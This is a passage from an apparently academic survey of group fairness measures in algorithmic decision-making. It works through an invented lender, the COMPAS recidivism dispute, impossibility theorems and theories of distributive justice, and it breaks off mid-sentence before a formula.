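Pooling can also conceal a gap. Suppose a different lender approves 80% of applicants from group A and 60% from group B for car loans, and 40% and 20% for business loans. Group B's approval rate is 20 points lower for both types of loan. Each group has 1,000 applicants. If 250 people in group A and 750 in group B apply for car loans, and the rest apply for business loans, the lender approves 500 people from each group. An assessor who saw only the totals would report demographic parity.

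An assessor can detect such effects by comparing the totals with the figures for each branch, product or department. Deciding which figures to rely on is harder. Conditional statistical parity, one of the measures in Bian and You's survey, requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on factors that someone has declared legitimate. The kind of loan seems legitimate if applicants chose it freely. But if the lender's staff steered group B towards business loans, an assessor who relied on the separate rates of 60% and 10% would miss this unfair treatment, and the overall ratio of 0.40 would more accurately reflect how group B fared.

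### Parity for each attribute but not for both

A rule can treat men and women equally on average, and lighter- and darker-skinned people equally on average, while treating some combinations badly. Buyl and De Bie give an illustration, which works out as follows with 100 people in each combination and these approvals:

| | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
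| Women | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Every total is 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00 for both sex and skin tone. Yet darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men each have a selection rate of 30% and an impact ratio of 0.43. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result, though it can happen unintentionally.

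Most of the group measures in Bian and You's survey cover only one protected attribute at a time, and applying them to several takes extra work. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so the lender's 2,000 applicants would average about two per combination.

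Rates are unreliable for small groups. If a lender approves each applicant at random with a 50% chance, then in a group of 20 it will approve between 6 and 14 people, or 30% to 70%, about 96% of the time. A 30% rate may thus mean little in a group of 20, even though it is strong evidence of a problem in a group of 1,000. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an assessor tests 100 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to have a problem even when none does. New York's rules let auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing unreliable ratios, but the smallest groups may get no ratio at all.

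### Missing groups and missing outcomes

All of these comparisons require the assessor to know who belongs to which group. Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending, so assessors often infer them from names and addresses. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an assessor guesses correctly for 80% of the people in each of the lender's groups, and the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The people labelled A will have a selection rate of 44% and those labelled B 26%. The impact ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.59, even though the lender's decisions are the same.

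Buyl and De Bie note that members of disadvantaged groups may distrust anyone who asks them directly for sensitive information, and that disclosing someone's sexual orientation or gender identity can endanger that person. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, and the final law kept a similar exception. In the United States, by contrast, the EEOC voted in December 2026 to end the reports in which companies gave their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Those reports counted employees rather than applicants, so they could not provide selection rates, but the commission had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

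Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Tools that predict crime usually learn from arrests, and Buyl and De Bie note that arrest rates are not comparable between groups if the police watch one group more closely. In lending, suppose the lender's staff chase late payments more aggressively in group B and record 20 people who eventually repaid as defaulters. The apparent repayment rate among group B's approved applicants falls from 80% to 70%. An assessor would then conclude that the lender had been too generous to group B, when it had actually recorded the same behaviour more harshly. This error can affect equal opportunity, equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration, because they all depend on recorded outcomes. It does not affect demographic parity, which uses only selection rates, and this is one practical reason to report demographic parity even for those who doubt that selection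 rates should be equal.

The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it can check predictive parity from its own records but not equal opportunity. In group A, it approved 400 people who repaid and refused 500 people, any number of whom might have repaid. The true positive rate in group A could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 100%. In group B, with 160 approved repayers and 800 refusals, it could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. An auditor who reports a single true positive rate for either group has made an assumption about the refused applicants and should state it.

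One remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the rule would refuse. If the lender did this for 100 people in each group, it would expect about 20 in group A and 5 in group B to repay. The lender gains $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, so the experiment would cost it about $67,500. It would also leave about 175 people with debts they could not repay.

### Checking many subgroups at once

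Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a way to look for gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). Their measure, subgroup fairness, covers a large collection of subgroups that simple rules can describe, such as "women over 50 in group B". For each subgroup, the assessor multiplies its share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. The result must not exceed a chosen limit γ:

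(share of population) × |overall rate − subgroup rate| ≤ γ.

In the table of men and women, each combination of sex and skin tone makes up a quarter of the population and has a rate 20 percentage points from the overall rate, so each scores 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. With γ set at 0.01, the table fails the rule, even though it passes for sex and skin tone separately. Bian and You give a parallel version for false positive rates, which uses the share of the population that is in the subgroup and has a negative outcome. Groups A and B both score about 0.023 on it.

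Multiplying a subgroup's disparity by its share of the population keeps noise in tiny subgroups from dominating the result, but it can hide serious mistreatment. Suppose a lender approves half of its 2,000 applicants but refuses all 20 people in one subgroup. The subgroup scores 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, half the limit of 0.01. At a 50% approval rate, the chance of 20 refusals out of 20 is about one in a million, so concern about small-sample noise doesn't justify the low score.

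Searching the collection for a violation is also difficult. Kearns and colleagues proved that it can be as hard as a general learning problem for which no efficient method is known, so in practice they use approximate searches. An assessor can directly verify any mistreated subgroup that such a search finds, but a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that none exists.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, does something similar for scores. The assessor chooses a collection C of overlapping groups and a tolerance α. Within each group in C, after setting aside at most a fraction α of its members, the people who receive the same score must have an average true probability within α of that score. Ordinary calibration within groups checks A and B, and multicalibration could also check nurses, nurses in group B, and nurses in group B with short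 credit histories. If C includes nurses, this partly answers Hu's objection that a score of 0.7 can mean something different for them.

The method for achieving it resembles the one Roth and Tolbert use to reconcile two models. An algorithm searches for a group and a score level where the predictions are wrong on average, corrects them, and searches again. In the earlier example, all 1,300 refused applicants scored 0.11, but 20% of the 500 in group A would repay. Raising all 500 scores to 0.20 reduces the model's total squared error by 500 × 0.09², or about 4. As with Roth and Tolbert's method, the corrections must eventually stop. They make the predictions more accurate, unlike a rule that forces selection rates to be equal.

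The guarantee covers only the groups in C, which someone has to choose. A larger collection protects more people but needs more data, and searching it can be as hard as auditing for subgroup fairness. Multicalibrated scores do not produce equal selection rates or error rates. A lender that applies one cut-off to accurate scores will still approve a smaller share of a group with a lower base rate. The corrections also rely on recorded outcomes. A lender with records only for people it approved can correct the scores of similar applicants, but has little basis for correcting the scores of the kinds of applicants it has always refused.

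## Choosing between group measures that conflict

The invented lender passes two of the five group measures and fails the other three, so its defenders and critics can both quote correct figures. A real dispute of this kind began in May 2016 over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Most later arguments about which measure fairness requires stem from it.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida. The reporters searched public records for new arrests within two years and counted these as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

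| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders not flagged) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

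ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, pointed to the last row, which shows that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. It called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ. ProPublica replied that Northpointe's measure reflected the view of a judge, who sees a flag and wants to know how often flags are right. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged.

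Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. In one sentence of that reply, ProPublica mistakenly describes these figures as the shares of higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS misclassified. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. With higher-risk defendants as the denominator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses, COMPAS would look slightly harder on white defendants, and ProPublica's main finding would disappear.

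*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that an error in how the reporters built their data file raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the share of flagged defendants who reoffended but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's finding still holds. Because the data rely on arrest records, some defendants whom ProPublica counted as not reoffending may have done so. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

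### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were arguing about quantities that a single equation ties together. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and call the share of positive predictions that are right PPV, for positive predictive value. The rule correctly flags TPR × pN people, where TPR is the true positive rate, and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so

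FPR × (1 − p)N = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR × pN.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. In ProPublica's data, this factor is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and true positive rate for Black defendants as it had for white defendants, the false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants. The difference in base rates is therefore enough to produce a gap of 15 percentage points, and the actual gap was 21.

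Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS lowered the Black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping its flags equally reliable for both groups (equal PPV), it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ, for instance by using different cut-offs for the two groups.

The lender is in the same position. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Since 80% of approved applicants repay and the lender approves 80% of good risks in both groups, the false positive rate has to be 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Suppose a regulator insists on equalised odds, and the lender raises group B's false positive rate to 20% while keeping its true positive rate at 80%. It still approves 160 good risks, but it also approves 160 bad risks instead of 40, so only half of the 320 people it approves repay.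 The lender used to break even on group B and now loses $48,000. No one in group B who would repay is better off, and 120 more people default.

The lender could instead cut group A's false positive rate to 5%. If it still wanted 80% of its approved applicants to repay, it would have to refuse 300 good risks in group A whom it now approves. The false positive rates would then be equal, but the true positive rates would differ, at 20% in group A and 80% in the other group.

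Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people who have the outcome is the same in each group, and the average score of people who do not have it is also the same in each group. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

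Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would not, and suppose both are the same in every group. If a share p of a group would repay, the group's overall average score is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration requires this average to equal p. With x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, group A's average is 0.50, which matches its base rate, but group B's is 0.38, well above its base rate of 0.20. Both averages can match their base rates only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

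The exceptions are of little practical use. When base rates are equal, a lender can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score doesn't help it predict who will repay. Chouldechova's equation also allows an exception for a lender that never approves a bad risk, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups, but hardly any lender can be that sure. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect predictions. This result applies to human judgment as much as to algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up, and philosophers have been arguing about that since.

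### The case for calibration alone

One response is that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness, so the conflict between them is harmless. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) looks for a prediction method that is obviously fair and checks which measures it fails. In the example, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The method uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

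Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
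| Share of heads predictions that are right | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

Every row differs between the rooms, yet no one seems to have grounds to complain of unfair treatment because of their room. The method makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 50%. Hedden concludes from this example that, of the eleven measures on his list, only calibration within groups might be a necessary condition of fairness.

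The example shows that a fair method can fail the other ten measures. It is less clear how far this applies to lenders and courts. Hedden says that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence how the coins land. A reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts his conclusion for algorithms in general but denies that it covers most automated decision systems in use. According to the reply, the rejected measures may still be necessary for some of those systems.

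To see why the difference matters, suppose instead that the labels in room B are too dirty to read, so everyone there gets a score of 0.5. The scores are still calibrated, because half of the people in room B get heads. But if the organiser could have cleaned the labels and did not bother, the people in room B have a good complaint, and no test of calibration will reveal it. Hedden would probably accept this, since he doubts that calibration is sufficient for fairness. Similarly, lenders often know less about some groups than others, and this is seldom due to chance.

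The claim that calibration is necessary for fairness is also open to challenge. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes an ordinary hiring decision unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Hu disputes Hedden's argument for calibration, which is that a miscalibrated score has different evidential value depending on a person's group. In her example, a tool gives a score of 8 to Black and white people, aged 20 and 35, of both sexes. In each racial group and each age group, 80% of those scoring 8 have the outcome, but the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For Emily, who is white, female and 20, a score of 8 means an 80% chance of the outcome if we consider only her race, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider her race, sex and age together.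 Calibration by race does not settle which of these figures to use.

COMPAS has the same problem. Among defendants in its high category, ProPublica found that 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who relied on Northpointe's assurance that scores were equally predictive by race would have overestimated the risk posed by women in that category.

Hu adds that the defence of calibration assumes an odd state of knowledge, in which we know that race is the right group for judging each person's score but have no general way of finding the right group. If we had one, we could look up the probability directly and would not need the assurance. She leaves open that calibration may matter for some other reason. One plausible reason is that, without it, the same score can mean different chances of repayment in different groups. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance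 in group A and 85% in group B, a lender using one cut-off for both would turn away people in group B who were better risks than some it approved in group A.

### Average scores and base rates

Benjamin Eva rejects calibration as a requirement and proposes "base rate tracking" in its place. Differences between groups' average scores should match differences between their base rates, so that a lender does not treat one group as much riskier than another unless it is. His example, which Hu reproduces, is a tool that predicts accidents from drivers' credit scores:

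| Drivers | Accident rate | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

With equal numbers in each row, young and old drivers have the same accident rate and the same average score. The tool is not calibrated by age, since a score of 5% corresponds to different accident rates for young and old drivers. Eva still considers it fair to both age groups because the discrepancies cancel out.

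Hu is unconvinced, and her doubts seem reasonable. Credit is unrelated to accident rates among young drivers, so the tool has no good reason to double some of their scores. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver with a higher accident rate, and isn't helped by the fact that the tool favors old drivers with bad credit. Hu also thinks Eva's argument repeats the mistake she finds in Hedden's, because it infers how we should treat individuals from their group's base rate.

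A different objection, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that treating groups alike when their risks differ is not always wrong. For example, airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and most people regard that as fair.

Still, base rate tracking shows a disparity in COMPAS that Northpointe's defence left out. ProPublica noted that the tool flagged 59% of Black defendants when 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. Different base rates would explain why COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black defendants, but not why it flagged more Black defendants than reoffended and fewer white defendants than reoffended. This version of the comparison depends on the cut-off, since a higher one would have flagged fewer people in both groups. The invented lender satisfies base rate tracking exactly, because its approval rates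 of 50% and 20% equal its base rates.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is a weaker requirement than calibration, since every calibrated method meets it and so do some uncalibrated ones. They also prove that it still conflicts with equalised odds outside trivial cases. In the earlier example, if repayers average 0.7 and non-repayers 0.3 in both groups, the groups' average scores differ by 12 points but their base rates differ by 30, so the scores do not track base rates.

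### What error rates can reveal

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration and predictive parity are poorly suited to assessing fairness because they concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. For example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making one pay damages. She also points out that inaccuracy can benefit a group. An exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's is not clearly unfair to men if its errors mostly raise their grades.

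Hellman therefore looks at how a rule balances its two kinds of error. COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants, and about half its false negative rate for white defendants. That looks as if someone worried more about releasing dangerous Black defendants than about jailing harmless ones, and had the opposite priority for white defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Babic and Johnson King reason similarly. They hold that fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that the decision maker does not.

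The inference is less reliable than it looks. In Hedden's example, the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the method applies the same cut-off to both. The invented lender also uses one cut-off, and its ratio is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Dividing the numbers of errors instead of the rates gives 100/100 and 40/40, which is a ratio of 1 in both groups. So a lender can look biased or impartial depending on which version of the ratio an assessor picks.

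When the cut-offs are known, they are better evidence than error ratios. A lender that required a score of 0.8 from group A but 0.9 from group B would be treating a default as four times as bad as a missed good loan in group A and nine times as bad in group B, and would have to explain why. Error ratios are more useful when nobody can observe a cut-off, as with a judge who decides case by case.

Long (2020) goes further in *Fairness in machine learning*, arguing that equal false positive rates do not track anything about fairness. Like a selection rate, a false positive rate depends partly on who else is in the group. Suppose 1,500 more people from group A apply to the lender, none of them could repay, and the lender refuses them all. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20% to 5%, the same as group B's. The lender now satisfies equalised odds without changing its rule. In Hu's account,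 Long accepts that a wrongly flagged person can complain of an error, but denies that the group's false positive rate shows that being in the group put this person at higher risk.

This is a strong argument against treating the rate as a definition of fairness, but the rate is still useful to an assessor. If a lender scored applicants by their group alone, its scores could pass a calibration check, but an assessor would see the problem in true positive rates of 100% for one group and 0% for the other.

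Hellman agrees that unequal error ratios do not amount to unfairness, but she thinks they give grounds to suspect it, because the data may be biased or the algorithm may be compounding an earlier injustice. Her preferred remedy is a more accurate algorithm, which could use race to decide how much weight to give other facts. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white people but not for Black people. She thinks American law allows this more often than developers assume. Hedden also accepts using group membership, in his case to preserve calibration. If the coins had no labels but we knew that every coin in room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B had a 0.3 chance, only a method that used the room could be calibrated. He would rather use the room than give up calibration.

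### Disadvantaged groups and matched comparisons

Unlike the rooms in Hedden's example, the groups that most people worry about are not interchangeable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. If the poor accuracy results from earlier injustice, people who use the model reinforce that injustice. Their view explains what is wrong in the room with the dirty labels, where somebody could have produced better predictions without making anyone worse off. Whether COMPAS was unfair by this standard is less clear. By ProPublica's counts, the tool was right about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, a small difference, and the counts don't show whether Northpointe could have done better.

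David Gray Grant defends equal error rates more directly in *Equalized odds is a requirement of algorithmic fairness* (2023). Anyone who holds that view needs to answer the coin example, where the error rates differ but nobody seems wronged. They could limit the requirement to groups with a history of disadvantage, but they would then have to explain why that history makes an otherwise harmless difference unfair.

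Fabian Beigang tries to reduce the conflict itself in *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023), by comparing people in one group with matched people in the other. Suppose another lender sees only whether applicants are strong risks, of whom 80% repay, or weak risks, of whom 10% do, and approves the strong ones. Group A has 600 strong and 400 weak applicants, and group B has 200 strong and 800 weak:

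| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, everyone | 25% | 5% |
| True positive rate, everyone | 92% | 67% |
| False positive rate, matched applicants | 10% | 10% |
| True positive rate, matched applicants | 80% | 80% |

The matched rows compare 200 strong and 400 weak applicants from each group. The two groups' base rates are equal, so the impossibility results no longer apply. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants repay.

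As with the Apple Card regression, the answer depends on which facts the assessor holds equal. Matching may also leave a gap that needs explaining. Among defendants in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. She then adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, a statistical method similar to matching, and the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

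### Unfairness itself or a sign of it

These authors disagree about what it means to fail a measure as well as about which measure to use.

| Measure | Author | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | Hedden | Possibly unfair in itself |
| Base rate tracking | Eva | Unfair in itself |
| Equalised odds | Grant | Unfair in itself |
| Accuracy for disadvantaged groups | Lazar and Stone | Unfair in itself, if developers could reasonably improve the model |
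| Balance of false positives and false negatives | Hellman; Babic and Johnson King | Evidence of unfairness |
| Equal false positive rates | Long | Nothing about fairness |

Hedden accepts that failing the other measures on his list can also be evidence of unfairness, though the strength of that evidence depends on how many clear and borderline cases each group contains.

If unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, the lender has to equalise them, and approving 120 more people who will default would make its decisions fairer. If they are a warning of possible unfairness, the lender has to find out why they differ. The cause might be missing records, biased outcome data, a second cut-off or different base rates, and each calls for a different response. Narayanan regards all fairness metrics as diagnostics that can alert us to discrimination in the wider system, and says that developers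 should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. The examples above mostly support him, because each measure has a case in which an apparently fair rule fails it or an unfair one passes.

### Detention, help and loans

Which measure an assessor should give the most weight depends on what happens to the people who receive each prediction. When a flag leads to detention, people who would not have reoffended have the most to lose. Chouldechova shows that if a flag lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, then among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between groups is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a 12-month increase, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than their white counterparts. That is a good reason to put false positive rates first,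 even if base rates explain much of the gap.

However, equal rates would not justify the detention. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying that weighting to detention would require a probability of reoffending above 10/11, or 91%. Even in COMPAS's high category, only 61% of men reoffended. Chouldechova, by contrast, cites estimates that missing a reoffender is 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which would justify flagging anyone whose probability of reoffending is above 28%, or even 6%. People who accept such different weights will disagree about COMPAS regardless of how its errors are distributed by race.

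If the same flag brings an offer of drug treatment or housing, the people who lose out are those who are not flagged and go on to reoffend. The false negative rate therefore matters most, and white defendants have the stronger complaint, because COMPAS missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders. If places are scarce, the share of flags that are right also matters, because each mistaken flag uses up a place. An assessor should check that the offer is optional, since a treatment programme that sends people to jail for missed appointments is closer to a penalty. The assessor also needs outcomes from before the programme began, because when the help works, flagged people who would have reoffended no longer do, and counting them as false positives raises the measured rate.

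Loans fall between these cases. Equal true positive rates matter most to applicants who would repay. Predictive parity matters to those who borrow, because approval then carries the same risk of default in each group. The invented lender satisfies both criteria. It fails equalised odds only because bad risks are less likely to get a loan in group B than in group A, which is a weak complaint because those loans would probably end in default.

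The lender's failure on demographic parity is harder to assess. Chouldechova finds equal selection rates difficult to justify as an aim when predicting crime, but well suited to jobs and university places, where an institution may want or need to hire or admit groups in equal proportion. For loans, the case for equal selection rates has to rest on something other than predictive accuracy, such as a claim that past exclusion caused group B's low repayment rate and that lenders should help to undo it.

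## Justifying the choice with a theory of justice

Whether lenders should help undo past exclusion is a question of distributive justice, the part of political philosophy about who should get which benefits and burdens. Several researchers have tried to derive the right group measure from a theory of justice. Philosophers wrote most of these theories about whole societies, so applying them to a single lender takes some interpretation.

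### What the theories imply about the lender

Formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", requires organisations to let anyone apply and to choose applicants only by attributes relevant to the position. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, treat this as equivalent to deleting protected attributes from the data. The invented lender complies if it scores applicants only on facts that bear on repayment. Neither the gap between its approval rates of 50% and 20% nor the cause of that gap counts against it. Under this principle, an employer could still require a degree from every applicant even if prejudice had kept women out of university.

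Theories of desert hold that people should get what they deserve, for example through their effort or contribution. If good risks deserve loans, the lender has wronged one in five good risks in each group, which is 100 people in group A and 40 in group B. But repayment is an imperfect sign of desert, because someone whose parents would cover any missed payment is a good risk without having done anything to deserve it.

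In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended a more demanding principle, fair equality of opportunity. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social background. If applicants in groups A and B are about equally talented and hard-working, but upbringing has left group B less able to repay, the gap in base rates is unjust under this principle, however accurately the lender predicts it. Rawls gave fair equality of opportunity priority over his difference principle, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) quotes his statement that "fair opportunity is prior to the difference principle". So a society could not excuse unequal opportunities by showing that they raised the incomes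 of the poor. Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, so they apply more directly to schools and inheritance law than to one lender.

Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices but not those that result from luck. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* gives the example of an internship that requires fluent Spanish. Every student could have taken Spanish at school, but some speak it at home. Two students who skipped the class made the same choice, yet only the one from a Spanish-speaking home is likely to pass the language test. On this view, the lender should treat a default after reckless spending differently from a default after a factory closure, although its records may not show the cause of either.

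The economist John Roemer proposed adjusting for luck by comparing people by their rank within their own group, which avoids tracing everyone's history. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so Alice should have the same job prospects as Ben, and possibly better prospects than Bob. If the lender picks the highest-ranked applicants overall, it approves the top half of group A and the top fifth of group B. An applicant who ranks above 70% of group B is refused, while her counterpart in group A gets a loan. Giving people at the same rank in each group the same chance would make the selection rates equal, which is demographic parity. This assumes that the whole difference between the groups is luck. The extra loans would also go to the highest-ranked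 people among those now refused, who may not be the unluckiest.

Other philosophers doubt that equality matters in itself. Hertweck and colleagues describe Harry Frankfurt's example of ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units exist. If each person got four, everyone would die, while unequal shares could save eight. On Frankfurt's view, called sufficientarianism, what matters is that people have enough. The lender's worst refusals would then be those that leave someone without a necessity, such as a car to get to work. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they would favour the poorer of two applicants with the same score, whichever group each belongs to. Both views avoid the "levelling down" objection to equality. For example, the lender could achieve demographic parity by refusing 300 of the 500 people it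 now approves in group A, without helping anybody in group B.

Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) makes a different criticism of luck egalitarianism. According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green 2022), Anderson thinks it faces a dilemma: refusing to help disadvantaged people blames them for their misfortune, while giving them special treatment on the grounds that they are inferior expresses contempt. Her alternative, relational equality, aims at a society in which no group dominates another and everyone has equal standing. How much a gap in loan approval rates matters then depends on whether it helps to keep a group subordinate. A gap in loans for luxury watches hardly matters, but a gap in loans for homes and businesses is serious if it leaves people in group B dependent on landlords and employers from group A, even if every score is accurate.

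### From a theory to a measure

Heidari and colleagues translate equality of opportunity into statistics by giving each person two numbers. The number d is the benefit a person should get, considering only what we can fairly hold that person accountable for. The number a is the benefit the person actually gets. The difference,

u = a − d,

is an undeserved advantage if it is positive and an undeserved disadvantage if it is negative. Their Rawlsian version requires u to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same d.

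Suppose an applicant who would repay deserves a loan (d = 1) and one who would default does not (d = 0), and let a = 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A refused good risk has u = −1, and an approved bad risk has u = +1. At the invented lender, 20% of good risks in both groups have a disadvantage of −1. Among bad risks, 20% in group A but only 5% in group B have an advantage of +1, so the lender fails. This is the equalised odds test under another name. Other choices of d and a produce other measures:

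| Measure | What a person should get (d) | What a person gets (a) | Version of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | The true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The size of the error | Rawlsian |
| Full sufficiency | The prediction | The true outcome | Luck egalitarian |

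Some weak assumptions are easy to spot in the table. Equal accuracy treats an undeserved loan and an undeserved refusal as equivalent, although only the loan helps the applicant. Equalised odds assumes that everyone with the same outcome is equally deserving, but this doesn't hold for the applicant with rich parents.

Sufficiency assumes that people are accountable for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they crash. A more serious problem is that the derivation treats "approved" as the same rank in both groups. The lender's approved applicants are the top half of group A and the top fifth of group B, so they are not at the same rank by Roemer's method. This makes the link between sufficiency and luck egalitarianism weaker than the table suggests.

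Heidari and colleagues also use the mapping to reinterpret the impossibility results. On their reading, equalised odds and sufficiency conflict because they rest on different views of what people are accountable for. Usually at most one of those views is acceptable in a given setting, so there would be no moral reason to want both measures. This helps anyone who is sure whether outcomes or predicted risks justify unequal treatment. People who disagree about that will still disagree about which measure to use, but they will understand the reason for their disagreement.

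### A procedure for choosing, applied to the lender

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. It uses a principle called fair equality of chances, which Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, defend in its most recent form. People who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, irrespective of socially salient traits such as race. Write U for the benefit to the person, G for the group and J for the "justifier", the feature that makes unequal benefits acceptable. The requirement is

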